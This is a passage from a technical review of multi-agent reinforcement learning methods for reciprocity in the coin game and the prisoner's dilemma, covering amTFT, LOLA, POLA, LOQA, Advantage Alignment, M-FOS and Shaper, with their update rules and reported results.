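Grim scores nearly the same as a defector, even against pure cooperators (109 points). This is because it can mistake a different route to a coin for defection. A player can reach a coin diagonally ahead by moving up and then left, or left and then up. If Grim's cooperative policy would have gone up and the partner goes left, Grim treats this as defection and never cooperates again. In a long game with an independently trained partner, such a mismatch is almost certain to happen early.

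For the same move, amTFT simulates both routes. Both earn the partner the same reward, so it records a debit of about zero. Because the debit depends on what a move earns the partner, amTFT can cooperate with a partner that plays differently.

Grim also punishes forever, whereas amTFT forgives, and the tournament does not separate the effects of the two differences. The grim trigger described in the theory section punishes only after the partner takes a mismatched coin. It would ignore a harmless detour, so it might have done much better here even though it never forgives either.

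### A fixed teacher and a selfish learner

The tournament partners had finished learning, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested whether amTFT could teach cooperation. They paired an untrained, selfish learner with a teacher whose strategy was fixed. The learner came to exploit a purely cooperative teacher. It also learned to grab coins against a defecting teacher, but slowly, because the teacher left it few to practise on. When the teacher used amTFT, the learner learned to cooperate, and both players ended up with more points than with a selfish teacher.

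This result adds to the earlier argument about memory. The learner did not need its own rule for reciprocating because the teacher kept track of past grabs. For the learner, taking a mismatched coin tended to be followed by a period of low rewards, and it only had to value the future enough to connect the two. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not get the same experiment to work in their version of Pong, where the learner would have needed to look further ahead and its training became unstable.

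### Cheaper and more general versions

The simulations that amTFT runs take a lot of computation. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed an agent that only needs to track its own score. The agent cooperates while its total is above a moving threshold and defects while its total is below it. The researchers simulate games between two cooperators and games between a cooperator and a defector, then set the threshold between a poor result in the first kind of game and the average result in the second.

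They tested it in the coin game on an eight-by-eight board, with ten trained copies of each strategy, and reported that it was as effective as amTFT. However, the method's guarantees apply only in the long run, because bad luck as well as defection can lower a player's score.

This weakness appeared in a version of Pong where, each time a player scored, its partner had a one in ten chance of losing 20 points, instead of always losing 2. Over 1,000 steps, defectors could exploit the agent that watched its own score, and a partner earned 5.7 points less by cooperating with it than by defecting. With amTFT, which estimates the expected harm of each move, a partner earned 2.5 points more by cooperating.

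Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) later tested their own version of amTFT in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Long simulations made the debit so noisy that the agent often detected defection where there was none, so they compared only the immediate rewards of the actual and the cooperative move. They also made retaliation harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one trained to minimise the partner's reward. With these changes, amTFT agents from separate training runs generally cooperated in the coin game, so the original result did not depend on partners having trained together.

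Cooperation broke down more easily when the players could disagree about what counted as cooperation. Stastny and colleagues designed an asymmetric coin game in which the players earn the highest total reward by collecting shared coins together, but one player benefits more from these coins. The other player can take separate coins as compensation, which lowers the total. An agent trained to maximise the total may treat this as defection and retaliate, even though its partner is only aiming for a fairer split.

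When the first player maximised the total and the second also penalised inequality, a pair scored 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the best outcome by either standard. With the roles reversed, the score was 0.92, presumably because the player who stood to lose from a fairer split was now the one penalising inequality. This problem doesn't arise in the ordinary coin game, because the behaviour that gives the highest total also gives the two players equal shares on average.

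### Learners rewarded for matching their partner

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried to train agents to reciprocate without simulations or two ready-made policies. They trained two kinds of player together. An innovator is an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator also receives its own points, minus a penalty equal to the squared difference between its recent "niceness" and the innovator's. An imitator therefore loses reward by being either greedier or more generous than the innovator. Reciprocator, covered in a later section, also adds a reward for reciprocating.

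The experiments used two measures of niceness. One, designed by hand, gives a player −1 for each mismatched coin they take and reduces the weight of past coins by 5% per step, so a coin counts for less than half after 14 steps. If only the innovator has just taken a mismatched coin, the imitator can wait for the difference between their scores to fade or close it at once by taking one of the innovator's coins.

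For the learned measure, a network predicts the imitator's future return from what the innovator does. The niceness of a move is

Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the return that the imitator can expect in situation s, and Q(s, a) the return it can expect once the innovator has made move a. A move that leaves the imitator worse off than expected has negative niceness. The imitator then applies the same network to its own moves. This only works if the two players' situations look alike to the network, so Eccles and colleagues swapped the coin colours in what the innovator sees. The network is also unreliable for moves that the innovator rarely makes, and the researchers added a further penalty to keep the imitator away from them.

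Eccles and colleagues tested both versions on a five-by-five board in episodes of 500 steps. Pairing an innovator with either imitator produced higher total rewards than pairing two selfish learners, and a larger share of matching coins, including among those the innovator collected. Neither imitator came close to the nearly perfect cooperation of amTFT. They gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game with different rules for when coins appear.

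Over 100 episodes, the network gave an average niceness of −0.35 to taking a mismatched coin and almost exactly zero to taking a matching coin or none. It had evidently learned which coins mattered without being given that information. The value of −0.35 is small for a move that takes 2 points from the partner, probably because niceness is measured relative to the innovator's usual behavior. If the innovator usually takes mismatched coins, the partner's expected return already includes most of the loss by the time the innovator is next to one. The network also assigned negative values to moves that brought the innovator closer to the imitator's coins, so it attributed part of the loss to the approach.

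Eccles and colleagues think amTFT did better because its response to defection is clearer. A partner who takes a coin from amTFT soon faces a full defector, whereas an imitator becomes only slightly less generous, which gives a selfish learner a weaker signal.

### Who supplies the reciprocity

Foerster and colleagues object that amTFT's reciprocity is "directly coded into the algorithm via heuristics" rather than learned, which they say limits its generality. The description is accurate, because amTFT's designers defined cooperation as achieving the highest total score and wrote the rule for when and how long to retaliate. A high score for amTFT is therefore not evidence that self-interested learners would discover reciprocity, the result Foerster and colleagues hoped to achieve with their own method, LOLA. The objection also applies to the imitators, since their designers reward them for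 reciprocating, even if a network learns what counts as nice.

Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that does well with an unknown partner. A written rule suits this goal because a partner can understand it, and training requires little beyond ordinary self-play. Even a selfish agent has reason to use the rule, because amTFT earned more for itself in the teacher experiment than a greedy teacher did. Scripted reciprocators are also useful as test partners, so Melting Pot, a set of tests for multi-agent learning, includes them.

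Eccles and colleagues partly agree with the critics of amTFT about its generality, arguing that it struggles where no good simulator exists, where several different divisions of labour give the highest total reward, or where cooperation is a matter of degree. Their imitators also worked in two games with five players. In one of these, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. A selfish innovator playing with four imitators learned to clean it without a built-in rule to do so. But it cooperated only as long as its partners reciprocated, and the cleaning soon declined when the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the innovator and let them all continue learning.

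## Experiments in which two learners train together

The agents in the previous section reciprocated because their designers built reciprocity into a rule or a reward. Foerster and colleagues wanted reciprocity to emerge between two players who learn at the same time and receive only their own points. They started with a pair of naive learners.

### Two naive learners

Foerster and colleagues ran the coin game ten times with pairs of naive learners, and the pairs picked up coins regardless of colour. That corresponds to an own-colour rate of about one half and an average of about zero points.

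A naive learner loses points when its partner takes its coins, so it has a reason to reach them first. It has no reason to leave its partner's coins alone, because it never loses points by taking them.

### LOLA: learning with the partner's next step in view

Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), changes what the player tries to raise. A naive learner raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the partner as the partner is now. A LOLA player raises its return against the partner as it will be after one more learning step:

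V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

The player treats the partner as a naive learner with step size η, so the partner's expected step is

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

This step depends on the player's weights, θ₁, because the player's behavior affects which actions earn the partner more reward. The player can therefore influence the step by changing its weights.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

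V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The added part is the change in the partner's weights multiplied by how much those weights matter to the player. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Without the last term, this is the naive update. The second derivative in that term measures how changing the player's weights would alter the direction in which the partner learns. The factor before it measures how much the player would gain if the partner moved in that direction. Their product therefore pushes the player towards behaviour that leads the partner to learn something useful to the player. Differentiation also produces another term, because ∂V₁/∂θ₂ also depends on θ₁. Foerster and colleagues dropped this other term to concentrate on steering the partner.

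A game with only two coins is enough to see the effect. Blue comes to a red coin and leaves it with probability y. Red then comes to a blue coin. If Blue took the red coin, Red takes the blue one. If Blue left it, Red leaves the blue one with probability x. Leaving a coin costs a player 1 point and saves the partner 2. Compared with both players taking the coins, and ignoring what happens to the coins afterwards, the expected gains are

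Red: y(2 − x)  Blue: y(2x − 1)

Suppose x and y both start at one half. The slope of Red's gain with respect to x is −y, or −0.5 at the start, so a naive Red learns to return fewer favours. Once x falls below one half, Blue loses by leaving red coins and learns to take them, so both learners end up taking every coin.

For a LOLA player, the extra term is the product of η, 2 − x (how much Red gains as y rises) and 2 (how strongly x affects the slope of Blue's gain). At the starting point this comes to 3η, so the total slope is 3η − 0.5, which is positive if η is above one sixth. With η = 1 and δ = 0.1, a naive Red would lower x from 0.5 to 0.45, while a LOLA Red would raise it to 0.75. Blue now gains by leaving red coins and learns to do so more often.

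The example also shows that LOLA has no built-in preference for fairness. If η is 0.4 and Blue has learned to always leave the red coin, the two terms balance at x = 0.75. Red then reciprocates only three times in four, which is still enough to keep Blue cooperating. Red gains 1.25 points and Blue gains 0.5, whereas each would gain 1 with full cooperation.

Foerster and colleagues got a similar result when they paired different learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they could calculate all the derivatives exactly. Each cell gives the row player's average payoff per round.

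| | Naive partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA learner** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever partner it has. A LOLA player also earns more than a naive partner does. A more elaborate version, which models its partner as a LOLA learner, earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than ordinary LOLA's −1.04. Foerster and colleagues note, however, that a search method not based on gradients might still exploit LOLA.

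In the coin game, the returns can't be calculated exactly because the players use recurrent networks, so LOLA estimates both terms of its update from batches of episodes. The estimate of the second derivative multiplies each of the partner's rewards by how sensitive both players' earlier moves were to their weights. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. The noise had already lowered scores in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 with exact derivatives and −1.17 with estimates.

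About 80% of the coins LOLA players collected in the coin game were their own colour when each player could read the other's weights. Foerster and colleagues then removed this access. Each player instead fitted a network to its partner's observed moves, a technique called opponent modelling, and used that network's weights in the update. The share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%, and training became less stable.

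This seemingly modest fall cuts a pair's reward from 60% to 20% of what it would earn by collecting the same number of coins cooperatively. These percentages come from the formula in the theory section, because the paper plots the rewards without stating them as numbers.

Zhao and colleagues found bugs in the original coin game program, including one that gave the coin to Red whenever both players reached it at the same time, and they therefore consider the original coin game results irreproducible. They did reproduce LOLA's success in the prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't depend on that program's tie-breaking.

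### Why LOLA's result depends on how the policy is written

Different sets of network weights can produce the same policy. For example, swapping two internal units of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the moves the network makes. A player that uses opponent modelling can therefore predict its partner's moves perfectly and still estimate its partner's weights incorrectly.

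This matters because a gradient step is a step in the weights. Suppose one program stores a number θ that determines how often a player leaves mismatched coins, and another stores φ = θ/2 instead. The policies are identical, but the return is twice as sensitive to φ as to θ, so φ moves twice as far. Since θ is 2φ, the policy changes four times as much as it would with θ. With several weights, storing the same policy differently can change the direction of the step as well as its size. LOLA has this problem in both the player's own step and the step it expects from the partner.

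Zhao and colleagues showed that this can determine whether LOLA learns to cooperate. They trained players with one-round memory in a repeated prisoner's dilemma equivalent to Foerster and colleagues' version. Some policies were a table of five numbers, one for each situation, and others were neural networks. A third version used a rewritten table that could still represent any policy, but in which raising the number for one situation also lowered the other four. They compared LOLA with a version of their own method, proximal LOLA (POLA), and tuned the settings for each case. The results table gives the probability of cooperation, averaged over 20 runs.

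| Method and form of policy | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had | Only the player had | Neither had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, rewritten table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| POLA, network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
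| POLA, rewritten table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

With the simple table, LOLA learned tit-for-tat exactly. With the rewritten table, it learned to cooperate almost only after its partner had exploited it, which is nearly the reverse of reciprocity. POLA learned something like tit-for-tat in all three cases, though less firmly with a network. After cooperating, the network cooperated again with probability 0.99 if its partner had also cooperated and 0.45 if its partner had defected. The difference, 0.54, is barely above the 0.52 needed to make cooperation worthwhile for a patient partner, according to the inequality in the theory section.

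### POLA: limiting the change in behaviour

POLA removes the dependence on weights by measuring each step in terms of behaviour. Let π₁ and π₂ be the players' present policies. The player looks for the new policy π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β₁ · D(π₁, π₁′).

D measures how differently the old and new policies choose their moves, and β₁ sets the penalty for changing them. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The partner's expected policy π₂′ is the solution to a similar problem, in which the partner has already seen π₁′:

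π₂′ maximises V₂(π₁′, π₂′) − β₂ · D(π₂, π₂′).

Neither expression contains weights, so if two players start with the same policies written in different ways, they end up with the same new policies. Zhao and colleagues prove this assuming that each problem has a single best solution.

POLA's connection to LOLA comes from an older result that an ordinary gradient step exactly solves a cruder problem, in which a linear approximation replaces the return and the penalty applies to the squared change in the weights. Making both substitutions in POLA turns it back into LOLA.

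Solving the POLA problem exactly is usually impossible, so the researchers approximated it in the coin game as follows:

1. The player copies its partner's policy and simulates two learning steps for the copy, with a penalty for changing its behaviour.
2. It then improves its own policy by one step, taking into account how that policy affected the two simulated steps. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the one it started with.
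3. It repeats this 200 times, each time beginning again with the partner's actual policy, and only then adopts the result.

Every repetition uses three new batches of 2,000 simulated episodes, so a single update takes 1.2 million episodes. Training one pair took about a day on one graphics processor. The player also needs a simulator of the game, as amTFT did.

Zhao and colleagues compared POLA with LOLA-DiCE, a later form of LOLA that better estimates higher derivatives from sampled games. POLA uses the same estimates, and it becomes LOLA-DiCE if the player makes only one repetition and there are no penalties. The players had recurrent networks with 64 units and trained on the one-coin, three-by-three board in episodes of 50 steps.

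The POLA players collected a larger share of their own coins than the LOLA players and came close to the maximum of a third of a point per step. The LOLA players quickly learned to defect, and their training was very unstable afterwards. Seven other step sizes for the partner gave similar results. LOLA did worse here than in the original experiment, where its own-colour rate was 80%, but the two results can't be compared directly because Zhao and colleagues not only fixed the bugs but also used a different network, shorter episodes and the newer estimates.

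Two POLA players could also have scored highly together by cooperating unconditionally. To rule this out, the researchers paired the trained players with a scripted partner that always took the shortest path to the coin, whatever its colour. The POLA players came close to the best possible score against such a partner, which is about zero. An unconditional cooperator would have lost about 0.27 points per step, by the estimate in the theory section. The POLA players had therefore learned to stop cooperating with a partner that didn't reciprocate.

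POLA also worked with opponent modelling, although the players cooperated slightly less than when they had access to each other's weights. Each player needed 200 extra batches of games between updates to keep its model of the partner up to date. Because POLA depends only on the partner's behaviour, the model doesn't have to recover the partner's weights, but errors in the predicted moves still matter.

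POLA does not fix another weakness of LOLA. Each player's LOLA update assumes that its partner is a naive learner, but in self-play the partner also uses LOLA, so the assumption is wrong for both players. Zhao and colleagues point to COLA, developed at about the same time, which trains two update rules to be consistent with each other. However, COLA's definition of consistency still depends on how the policies are parameterized, a problem that POLA addresses.

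### LOQA: a partner that acts on its action values

LOLA and POLA are expensive because they simulate the partner's learning and then differentiate through it. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoided this with a simpler assumption about the partner, building on their earlier method, Best Response Shaping. The assumption concerns action values. The action value Q₂(s, b) is the discounted return that the partner can expect if it makes move b in situation s and then continues with its usual policy. LOQA players assume that the partner chooses moves with probability

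π₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum is over all the moves b′ the partner could make. The partner usually chooses the most valuable move but sometimes chooses others.

Suppose Blue is next to a red coin. Over the rest of the game, taking the coin is worth 2 points to Blue and leaving it is worth 1. With only these two options, Blue takes the coin with a probability of 73%. If Red starts to retaliate and this reduces the value of taking the coin to zero, the probability falls to 27%. Red has changed Blue's expected behaviour without working out how Blue's weights would change.

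The update builds on a quantity called the advantage, A₁(t), which is how much better the player's return is than it would have expected before the moves at time t. An ordinary policy gradient uses it to make the player's own good moves more likely. The LOQA update adds a term for the partner's move:

A₁(t) · ∂/∂θ₁ [log π₁(aₜ) + log π₂(bₜ)]

Here aₜ is the player's move, bₜ is the partner's move, and π₂ is the partner's policy under the assumption above. In an ordinary update, the second term would be zero, because the partner's policy doesn't contain the player's weights. Under the assumption, the partner's policy does depend on those weights, because the partner's action values depend on what the player does next. If the partner leaves a coin and this turns out well for the player, the update makes the player more likely to reward the partner afterwards. This raises the value of leaving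 coins for the partner and, under the assumption, makes the partner more likely to do it again.

The player estimates the value of the partner's actual move from the rewards in the rest of the episode, and uses a trained network to estimate the value of the moves the partner did not make. It can therefore calculate the whole update from games it has already played, without simulating a learning step or computing a second derivative.

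On the three-by-three board, two LOQA players earned about 0.3 points per step, while two unconditional cooperators earned 0.35. The 0.35 is slightly above the theoretical maximum of a third, but chance or minor differences in the rules could explain so small a gap. Against a partner that always defected, LOQA players averaged −0.05 and POLA players −0.03. Aghajohari and colleagues ran ten trained players of each kind for these comparisons.

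The LOQA players trained in self-play, but sometimes against an older version of themselves from a store of up to 10,000. Players trained without self-play, or without the older versions, still learned to reciprocate but cooperated less with each other and lost more to a defector.

The paper is inconsistent about its computing time and training settings. The main text gives two hours on an A100 graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA, while the appendix gives 15 minutes. The appendix also gives a batch size of 512 instead of 8,192 and a discount factor of 0.96 instead of 0.7. According to the appendix, the smaller batch made it quicker to train ten players, which suggests that the reported scores came from the appendix's settings. The higher discount factor is also more plausible because, by the estimate in the theory section, even permanent retaliation deters a player only if the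 discount factor is above 0.75.

### Larger boards

On a larger board, a player whose coin has been taken may need several steps to reach one of the partner's coins, and random play rarely produces such a delayed response. Aghajohari and colleagues used boards from three by three to seven by seven to test how this difficulty affects LOQA, POLA and M-FOS, a method that learns to steer its partner over many episodes. They trained three players for each combination of method and board size.

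To compare results across grid sizes, they multiplied the score per step by the greatest possible distance between a player and a coin. They counted a result as strong if a player scored at least 0.2 on this scale against another player trained with the same method, and at least −0.2 against a player that always defects. A player that always defects would fail the first test, and one that always cooperates would fail the second.

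All LOQA players reached this level on boards up to six by six, and two of the three did on the seven-by-seven board. No POLA or M-FOS player reached it on any board larger than three by three. LOQA was also at least ten times faster at reaching each level the researchers had set.

The threshold for "strong" is low, and a pair can pass it while still taking many of each other's coins. On a three-by-three board, where the greatest distance is two steps, a score of 0.2 means a tenth of a point per step, or 30% of the cooperative maximum. On a seven-by-seven board, where the maximum is a seventh of a point per step, the same score is only about 23% of the maximum.

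The comparison also somewhat favoured LOQA. The researchers kept the published settings for POLA and M-FOS on every board size. They mostly kept LOQA's settings too, but increased its batch size to 2,048 to reduce noise. POLA trained for ten hours, whereas its developers had needed a day for a single three-by-three run, though on a slower processor. The results show that LOQA works better on larger boards without much retuning, but they don't rule out that POLA could learn to cooperate there with different settings.

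### Advantage Alignment: the same idea in one formula

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues simplified LOQA further in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They kept the assumption that the partner acts on its action values but dropped the denominator of the formula for its policy. The part of the update that steers the partner then becomes the player's advantage at an earlier time, multiplied by the gradient of the value of the partner's move at that time with respect to the player's weights.

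That value depends on the player's later moves. By the usual policy gradient rule, each of these moves contributes in proportion to A₂(t), the partner's advantage at the time. Collecting everything that concerns the player's move at time t gives a single number that replaces the ordinary advantage:

A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

The sum covers all earlier times k, and β measures how strongly the partner acts on its values. The sum is positive if the interaction has so far gone better than expected for the player and negative if it has gone worse. The sign of the added term depends on the sign of the sum and on whether the present move is good or bad for the partner.

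| Interaction so far | Effect of the move on the partner | Added term makes the move |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Good | More likely |
| Better than expected | Bad | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Good | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Bad | More likely |

Suppose βγ is 1 and Red leaves an adjacent blue coin, so that A₁(t) is −1 and A₂(t) is 2. If Blue has recently left one of Red's coins and the sum is 2, the total is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and Red becomes more likely to leave such a coin. If Blue has taken Red's coin and the sum is −2, the total is −1 + (−2) × 2 = −5, and Red becomes less likely to leave it. Reciprocity comes from multiplying the sum by A₂(t), both of which Red can estimate from ordinary games.

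Duque and colleagues prove that the added term in LOQA has the same form except for a scaling factor. They also show that LOLA's second-order term is a sum of products of the two players' advantages, but only under a condition on the weights that neural networks generally don't meet.

They also prove that the added term disappears when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, because no move a player makes is then better or worse than expected. They present this as a sign of stability. It also means that the method does not push two players away from mutual defection once they have fully settled into it, so the players have to find reciprocity before then.

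In the coin game, Advantage Alignment players cooperated with each other and with players that always cooperate, and players that always defect could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues describe the results as similar to LOQA's. They tested only the three-by-three board, and training took 30 minutes on an A100 GPU. They give the penalty for a mismatched coin as 3 points instead of the 2 used in earlier papers. Unless this is an error, the scores are not directly comparable.

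It is a little surprising for a self-interested player to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, because it would earn more by taking every coin. Tit-for-tat also cooperates with such a partner. A player that has trained mostly against partners that retaliate has little reason to learn that an unconditional cooperator won't.

Independent support for the two newer methods is weaker. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) excluded both from its tournaments after they failed its reproduction checks. Its scores also leave out self-play, so they cannot be compared with the results above.

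### Cooperation between copies

In all four methods, each player tries to raise only its own return. It uses its partner's rewards to help predict what the partner will learn, and a LOLA player would exploit its partner if it could, as the two-coin example showed. When such players cooperate with each other but not with a player that always defects, they have learned reciprocity out of self-interest.

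The players need a lot of information about each other. LOLA and POLA players read their partner's weights unless they use opponent modelling. Aghajohari and colleagues assume access to the partner's real action values, although they say a player could use its own estimate instead. An Advantage Alignment player has to estimate how good each move is for its partner. This information is easy to get when one program trains both players and the game is symmetric. If the partner's rewards or way of learning were unknown, the player would have to guess, and LOLA's fall from 80% to 60% suggests how much guessing can worsen the results.

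Successful self-play can also undermine reciprocity, because once both players always cooperate, neither practices responding to defection. Aghajohari and colleagues saw this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where LOQA players became less likely to retaliate after training for too long in games where both always cooperated. Since neither player defects, this change wouldn't show up in their scores against each other, only in a test with a partner that defects.

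Even that test does not show whether the players reciprocate in a way that others would recognise. Two copies of a player could begin each game with an unusual detour and cooperate only with a partner that makes the same detour. They would get a nearly perfect score together and would not lose to a constant defector, but they would not cooperate with a tit-for-tat player that walked straight to its own coin. The reward does not discourage such a convention if the players only meet copies of themselves.

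Pairing players from separate training runs makes this more likely to be noticed, because it would stay hidden only if both runs arrived at the same detour independently. Duque and colleagues did this when they matched ten trained players of each kind against ten of another. Players from separate runs of one method still share a network design, a learning rule and a set of training partners. They may therefore retaliate equally quickly, or tolerate the same number of lost coins, when a player trained by another method would not.

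## Experiments against a partner that is still learning

A LOLA player looks only one learning step ahead. A player that looked further ahead might leave its partner's coins alone for several episodes, until the partner learned to do the same, and then benefit from that habit for the rest of the partner's training. M-FOS and Shaper train a player, called the shaper, to plan on this scale. The shaper plays against a naive learner and tries to maximize its own total reward over the learner's lifetime.

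### Training over whole lifetimes

The training consists of one loop inside another:

1. The researchers create a naive learner with random weights.
2. The shaper and the learner play an episode, usually in many parallel copies.
3. The learner updates its weights to raise its own reward. The shaper's weights stay fixed, but it can change its behaviour in response to what it has seen.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the lifetime ends.
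5. The researchers adjust the shaper's weights to raise its total reward over the lifetime, and start again with a new learner.

If θ₂(t) stands for the learner's weights in episode t, the shaper tries to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂(1)) + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(2)) + … + V₁(θ₁, θ₂(T)).

The learner's first weights, θ₂(1), are independent of the shaper, but all later weights depend on θ₁ because the learner acquired them by playing against the shaper. To use this dependence, LOLA has to differentiate through the learner's update. Here the shaper tries variations over many lifetimes and keeps those that raise the total, so it needs no access to the learner's weights or learning rule.

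This total does not reward the shaper for being fair. By the estimates in the theory section, a player with a cooperative partner earns 0.33 points per step by cooperating and 0.64 by grabbing every coin. A shaper that always grabs every coin gives the learner no reason to hold back. But if it could do so in every second episode without losing the learner's cooperation, it would average almost 0.5 points per step, while the learner would get 0.03. The best plan for the shaper may therefore be to reward the learner just enough to keep it cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich, by contrast, wrote the rule for their amTFT teacher to make cooperation rewarding for both players.

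### M-FOS

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which is "model-free" because it contains no model of how the partner learns. It treats a whole episode as one move in a larger game. For each move, the M-FOS agent chooses its policy for the next episode, and its reward is what that policy earns in the episode.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS receives the partner's policy directly, since it consists of only five probabilities. In the coin game the partner is a neural network, and M-FOS receives only the games from the last episode. M-FOS has two recurrent networks. The outer one processes those games and produces a short list of numbers. The inner one receives these numbers along with the board and chooses the moves. The inner network's memory lasts for one episode, so any information about earlier episodes has to come from the outer network.

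The researchers trained both networks together with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The partner also learned by PPO, but its network had no memory and saw only the board. The partner therefore could not reciprocate within an episode, and M-FOS could change the partner's behaviour only through what the partner learned between episodes. A lifetime was 16 episodes of 16 steps each, played on a three-by-three board.

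| Score of: | With an M-FOS partner | With a naive partner |
|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | 20.56 | 44.26 |
| **Naive learner** | −24.62 | 4.25 |

The paper doesn't give the unit for these figures. No player could earn 44 points in 16 steps, so they are probably totals over the 256 steps of a lifetime. If so, M-FOS gained 0.17 points per step against a naive learner, which lost 0.10 per step.

The paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments show how such a lopsided result can arise. M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the naive learner −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then alternated between defecting and a policy close to extortion. Extortion is a known type of strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the partner the smaller share of the gains. The learner's policy swung back and forth and never caught up.

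The learner could have scored −2 per round by always defecting, which is better than it did by learning. Each update improved its policy against the one M-FOS had used in the last episode, which M-FOS had already replaced. Lu, Willi and colleagues also tried a partner that saw M-FOS's next policy and worked out the best response to it in advance. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, so its score did not depend entirely on the partner responding to an outdated policy.

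The score of 20.56 for two M-FOS players comes from separate training. Two shapers that learn against each other from scratch can easily end up defecting, because they face the same problem as two naive learners, in a larger game. The researchers therefore started by pairing M-FOS with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS players. The name M-FOS thus covers players that were trained differently and behave differently. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training against naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while the self-play training leads to reciprocity.

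The evidence for reciprocity is better in the prisoner's dilemma, where the M-FOS players' final policies were close to tit-for-tat. For the coin game, the paper reports only the score, which two unconditional cooperators could also have earned. Over 256 steps, that score comes to only 0.08 points per step, about a quarter of the maximum on a one-coin board of that size.

The method also needs a lot of play, because each lifetime of play yields only one total score to learn from. In *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the shaper's learning algorithm with a simpler one that they could analyse, and found that the amount of play the simpler algorithm needs grows exponentially. They checked this in matching pennies, a much smaller game than the coin game.

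### Cooperation, exploitation and suppression

A shaper could score 44.26 whether its partner did well or badly. The sum of the two scores is more informative, because each matching coin adds 1 point to it and each mismatched coin subtracts 1.

M-FOS and a naive learner together scored 19.64, compared with 8.50 for two naive learners. But the whole gain went to M-FOS, the shaper, and the naive learner scored 29 points less than it would have with another naive learner.

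Lu, Willi and colleagues also plotted the naive learner's own-colour rate, which rose over its lifetime with M-FOS. The learner still finished with −24.62 points, so the rise alone does not show that it learned to cooperate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) nevertheless credits M-FOS with guiding a naive partner to "socially optimal cooperation" in the coin game, which that score contradicts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article on the method, *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, fits the evidence better because it describes opponent shaping as a way to extort as well as to induce cooperation.

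A partner with a high own-colour rate is leaving the shaper's coins alone, and its reward shows whether it gets anything in return. If its reward is also high, the shaper has induced cooperation that benefits both sides. If its reward is negative, the shaper is exploiting it.

The partner can also end up with a negative score because it reaches the coins too late. The shaper has played thousands of games by the time it meets a newly created learner. If the shaper reaches most coins first, the learner rarely gets a reward and has little to learn from. The two sets of counts below, invented for illustration, both give scores of 44 and −24, close to the published ones.

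| | Shaper: matching | Shaper: mismatched | Partner: matching | Partner: mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner rarely reaches a coin | 30 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Partner collects well, shaper ignores colour | 22 | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The partner's own-colour rate is 100% in both rows, and only the number of coins it collects separates the two cases. In the first row, the partner has hardly learned to play. In the second, it has learned to play well and to leave the shaper's coins alone, and the shaper takes advantage of this.

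### Shaper

Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS to make Shaper, which uses a single recurrent network instead of two. The network keeps its memory between episodes, so it can track both what the partner has just done and how the partner's habits are changing. In the coin game, Shaper has 2,272 weights, compared with 6,896 in their version of M-FOS.

Parallel games create a problem for this memory. The partner plays a batch of games at once and makes one update based on all of them, but each copy of Shaper's memory records only one game. If the partner lost most of its coins in 99 games and none in the hundredth, the memory of the hundredth would be a poor guide to what the partner is about to learn. Shaper therefore mixes the memories at each step:

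new memory = λ · (average over all games) + (1 − λ) · (memory of this game)

The second part gives each copy information about its own board. The M-FOS program already used this idea, although its paper did not discuss it. When Khan and colleagues tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, it helped only M-FOS, and only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it sped up training. They suggest that Shaper did not benefit because its longer memory already holds enough information about the partner.

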